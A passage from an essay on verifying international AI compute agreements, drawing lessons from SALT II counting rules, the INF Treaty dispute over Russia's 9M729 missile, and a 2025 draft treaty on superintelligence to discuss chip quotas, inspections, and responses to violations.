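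Each side could have up to 820 land-based launchers in this category. A state could keep a new launcher out of the count only by giving it visible features that set it apart. The treaty treated bombers similarly. The Soviet Union agreed to alter its 31 tanker aircraft of a bomber type so that satellites could confirm they could not carry out a bomber's mission.

The rule worked against the Soviet Union at two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé told Henry Kissinger in the autumn of 1976 that all 180 launchers there were of the type built for the SS-19, which had MIRVs. Some held the older SS-11, which did not, and American intelligence had "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said that most of the 180 held missiles without MIRVs.

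Gromyko called the American concern "artificially contrived" and insisted that satellites could tell the launchers apart. But he agreed to count all 180 as MIRVed, which he described as quite painful. In return, the United States did not limit how many of the heaviest Soviet missiles could have MIRVs. The two fields used up 22 per cent of the Soviet quota of 820 MIRVed launchers. If the Soviet negotiators were telling the truth, at least 91 of the launchers counted towards that quota did not hold MIRVed missiles.

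The rule settled the argument about the two fields, but the ceilings were high. If all 820 launchers held missiles with ten warheads, the most the treaty allowed on a land-based missile, they could carry 8,200 warheads. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) says SALT II limited these weapons only moderately. Once a launcher counted against the quota, the treaty also gave its owner no reason to leave a single-warhead missile in it.

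Carter told Gromyko about another gap, which would let a state test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with a set of warheads already tested on another missile. SALT II therefore allowed each side only one new type of land-based long-range missile. It defined a new type partly as one that differed from existing missiles by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or payload. START I kept the basic method. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads tested on that type.

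### A counting rule for closed data centres

An AI agreement could make a similar presumption about data centres. Suppose each state may use up to 400,000 H100-equivalents for training at any one time, and as many as it likes for inference. Only the chips that are training would count against A's quota at sites B can monitor, while every chip at a closed site would count as training all the time.

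| Chips at A's closed site | Quota left for A's open sites | Quota left if A opened the site and B confirmed that a tenth of its chips were training |
|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 300,000 | 390,000 |
| **300,000** | 100,000 | 370,000 |
| **400,000** | None | 360,000 |
| **450,000** | None, and A is 50,000 over the limit | 355,000 |

The 400,000 chips at A's closed site use up its whole quota, even if the army only translates documents with them. A can keep its secrets and let no one inside, but it has to give up civilian training. Any training at its open data centres would be a violation, and B could detect it there with the methods described earlier.

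B still needs to know how many chips the closed site holds. It could estimate a maximum from the electricity supply, which is visible from outside unless A generates power underground. At the 1,470 watts per chip assumed earlier, a site would need 588 megawatts to run 400,000 H100s. But chips three years newer than the H100 might do about four times as much work per watt, so a site that had them could reach the same quota with 147 megawatts. If the rule treated every closed site as having the newest chips, an army with old ones would use up its quota four times too fast. To avoid this, the army would have to prove which chips it had, and that might require letting inspectors in.

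The rule works much less well for a cap on individual models. A closed site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That might be thousands of small training runs or a single run more than 12 times over a cap of 10²⁶. To presume the worst, B would have to assume that the site spent the whole year on one model. The largest closed site that could not break the cap would then have

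10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 7,900 H100s

If B assumed the run could last five years, the limit would fall to about 1,600. Few armies are likely to accept a limit that low, so a counting rule works better for a quota on total training than for a cap on each model.

SALT II's rule also relied on silos being hard to hide. A closed data centre counts against the quota only if B knows about it, so the rule gives A a reason to conceal the site's existence. Once the site counts, A gains nothing by leaving its chips idle. B should therefore set the quota at a level it could tolerate if every closed chip were training.

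### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed public attempt to write such a treaty is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets low caps on training. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

Each party would have 120 days to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The parties would update their registers every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

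The 120 days are a weak point because a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 400 times the draft's threshold for banning training, before inspectors had a complete list. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could instead register sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They acknowledge that registering sites in stages could give states more opportunities to set up secret data centres.

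Military sites would not be exempt. The technical body could use more automated monitoring there and give foreign inspectors less access, but it would still have to confirm that nobody was doing forbidden training. If it couldn't, the chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This is stricter than a counting rule, because a closed site would lose all its computing rather than use up a quota. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

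However, the United States and China could each veto any decision of the technical body, including an order to switch off chips at their own bases. In a challenge inspection, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But every inspection would need the consent of all council members, so China and the United States could each block visits to their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement with two dominant members would need a similar rule, or a fixed number of inspections that neither could refuse.

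The council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. Because it would again need consensus, in practice it could not punish the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, though it could punish others. A party with credible evidence of a violation could also act alone. It would normally start with sanctions and, as a last resort, could sabotage a data centre with a cyberattack or bomb it. The other parties would agree not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. It is hard to imagine either of those two countries, both nuclear powers, accepting an air strike on its own territory on those terms. Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action against dangerous programmes, and that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely.

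They also respond to the objection that no government wants such a treaty. They concede that the political will was missing in 2025 but expect it to grow if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. Governments would need that belief to comply with the treaty as well as to sign it. A government that holds it has little reason to cheat, because its own secret project could be fatal to it too, but a government that changed its mind after signing would see a large advantage in cheating.

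Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is more dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Once a dangerous model exists, they add, inspectors would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. They also thought in 2025 that large secret state data centres probably didn't exist yet. If they were right, each year of delay makes an honest baseline harder to establish.

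The proposed ban on some AI research is among the most controversial parts of the treaty. Scher and colleagues defend it with an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, less than one H100 could do what takes 16 when the treaty begins, and inspectors would have to look for single chips. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, so the research ban, which keeps the training caps useful, is also among the hardest parts of the treaty to verify.

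Some readers fear that the power to track chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse these powers but think an uncontrolled race is more dangerous, because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. They propose narrow legal authority and international oversight as safeguards. These safeguards might restrain a democracy with independent courts, but would do less in a state where the same government runs the courts and the monitoring.

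### What to do with ambiguous evidence

B's first evidence of a violation will often have an innocent explanation, so arms agreements usually provide a private channel for questions. SALT II used a standing commission where either side could raise "situations which may be considered ambiguous". The two sides could also give each other information there, but they were not required to.

The limits of that channel became clear when the Soviet Union developed the SS-25 missile. American officials argued that the missile was a second new type, and therefore a violation, because its payload differed from that of an older missile by more than 5 per cent. Soviet officials said it was a permitted improvement of the older missile. The Soviet Union had encrypted some of its test data, so the two sides disagreed about a measurement that they couldn't both check. A precise limit in a treaty helps only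 if both parties have the data needed to check it.

Later agreements made some voluntary steps mandatory. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must answer a request for clarification within ten days. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the accused state would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation did not resolve the concern, the other state could ask for a challenge inspection.

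Even this may be too slow. It allows five days for an explanation and one for access, not counting the council's deliberations. In those six days, about 4,800 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level the draft bans. B would need a safeguard while the two sides talk, such as a temporary pause at the suspected site or an immediate copy of its power and network records.

The agreement also needs responses to violations that are stronger than a complaint but short of withdrawal. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the usual punishment for cheating has been to stop complying as well, which destroys the agreement. They prefer penalties that end when the violator returns to compliance. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had one, known as snapback. UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them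 suspended, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, but they were not enough to bring Iran back into compliance.

The last step is withdrawal, for which SALT II required six months' notice. That was reasonable when new missiles took years to build, but in six months a site with 100,000 H100s can perform about six times the computation needed to break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, though a state planning to leave would have a strong reason to remove the switches from its own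 chips first.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

Better detection would not solve every compliance problem. Years before either country left the INF Treaty, the United States found out that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, but it never persuaded Russia to give the missile up.

The Obama administration raised the issue privately in 2013 and publicly in July 2014. An official told Arms Control Today that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in their assessment. But the government did not name the missile, so Russia could claim not to know which one the Americans meant. When the United States published the name in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its range was within the 500-kilometre limit.

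The evidence was hard to share. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that the long-range test from a fixed stand and the shorter-range test from a mobile launcher used the same missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) said this would probably require signals intercepted from the missile in flight. Publishing those signals could have shown Russia how to prevent future interceptions. The United States reportedly shared some of its evidence with European allies, but a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia had seen no definitive proof.

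The treaty had a commission for disputes like this. Technical experts from the two countries met five times between 2014 and the end of 2018, including two sessions of the commission. The first of these sessions, in November 2016, made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The treaty's inspections had ended 15 years earlier, so American experts had no right to examine the missile.

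The Arms Control Association recorded Russia's own charges that American missile defences and drones broke the treaty. Stefanovich (2020) notes that Russia had raised the drone issue in the commission in the early 2000s, arguing that armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. Its complaints were therefore not simply a reply to the American accusation about the 9M729. The argument about drones had some basis in the treaty's wording, but it also let Russia present a specific American charge as one side of a mutual quarrel.

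An article in The Moscow Times (January 2018) suggested that Russia could show the missile to American experts and let them measure features such as the fuel tank, under procedures that hid everything unrelated to range. A year later, Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container to foreign military officers in Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States stayed away because the container couldn't show how far the missile inside it would fly. Russia had chosen the object and the conditions by itself, whereas the article's proposal depended on both sides agreeing on them.

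By then Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, citing Russia's continued violation (Taheran, 2019). The withdrawal ended Russia's legal duty to destroy the 9M729. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in a region unless the United States did so first, but it dropped that promise in August 2025.

The earlier example of two rivals helps explain this outcome. Compliance was worth 10 to each state, and cheating was worth −10 to a state that got caught. But if a state can keep the forbidden weapon after discovery and the other side's response does it little harm, getting caught might be worth 15. Cheating is then worth more than compliance even when discovery is certain, so better sensors can't make compliance the better choice.

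A violation may also be a sign that the agreement no longer suits one party. Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that Russia may have felt this way about the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev had signed in very different circumstances. He does not excuse the cheating, but argues that parties may need to adjust an agreement when the military balance shifts. An AI agreement could need adjusting within months if one side found a much better training method, so it would need frequent reviews as well as penalties.

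### Limits first or verification first?

Coe and Vaynman's theory supports building verification first. If one side can't detect cheating, the other has too much reason to cheat, and the agreement may collapse or do harm. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for verification tools before any particular limit. Such tools are also useful whichever limit governments later choose. But the wait could be long. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip security good enough for monitoring rival states would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

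Some of the work also requires an agreement of some kind first. The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of their dispute over the size of underground tests only after they agreed to measure explosions at each other's sites. Similarly, two AI companies or two friendly governments can test a network tap, but only the United States and China can find out whether they would both trust it. A joint trial at one unimportant data centre in each country would require political agreement but no limit on AI.

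Supporters of modest limits now argue that there will never be a perfect moment to negotiate. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating older agreements, including with its radar near Krasnoyarsk. They add that even a treaty that some parties violate can provide information that governments are free to share. For example, flights under the Open Skies Treaty helped the United States expose Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014 without revealing its intelligence sources.

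Reagan gave Soviet violations as his reason for abandoning SALT II's limits in 1986, so Egel and Vaynman are only partly right that violations did not bring the agreement down. But its failure didn't prevent the INF Treaty, which followed a year later.

For nuclear arms control, Perkovich proposes that states limit the capabilities they can monitor and agree on rules of behaviour for those they can't, such as cyber weapons. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path for AI that begins similarly. The United States and China would first promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and on the locations and capacities of their data centres, and announce major training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after these steps.

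These early steps would reveal less than inspections, and they would give B a baseline to compare with its own intelligence. They could also create false confidence if politicians mistook an accurate list of data centres for a complete one. Early limits may shift competition to whatever they leave out, as SALT I did when it capped launchers but not warheads.

Trachtenberg (2025), a former US defence official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* for rejecting agreements altogether, though he writes about nuclear weapons rather than AI. He argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing international order, so they will use agreements to restrain the United States while they build up their own forces. He points to repeated Soviet and Russian violations, and to the large growth in Soviet missile forces after the 1972 treaty on missile defences. He favours keeping lines of communication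 open but warns against turning talks into negotiations.

The violations are real, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is an even stronger example than the ones he gives. A state with a free press may also find it harder to cheat than a rival without one, so an unchecked limit could bind it more tightly. But the treaty didn't necessarily cause the growth in Soviet forces, and the United States was multiplying its own warheads in the same years. Rivals with opposed aims have also carried out agreements that both could check. The Soviet Union, for example, destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty. China and Russia could also complain because, as Perkovich observes, the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements, including two that the other side was complying with.

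Trachtenberg's argument is strongest where one violation could produce a lead that the other side can never make up. If superintelligence would provide such a lead, as some people expect, an unverified ban on it would be more dangerous than an unverified limit on missiles. B could reduce the danger by keeping its own chips and engineers ready to resume training as soon as it discovered cheating. A's head start would then be only the time between its violation and B's discovery. But if A did the same, it could break the agreement just as quickly.
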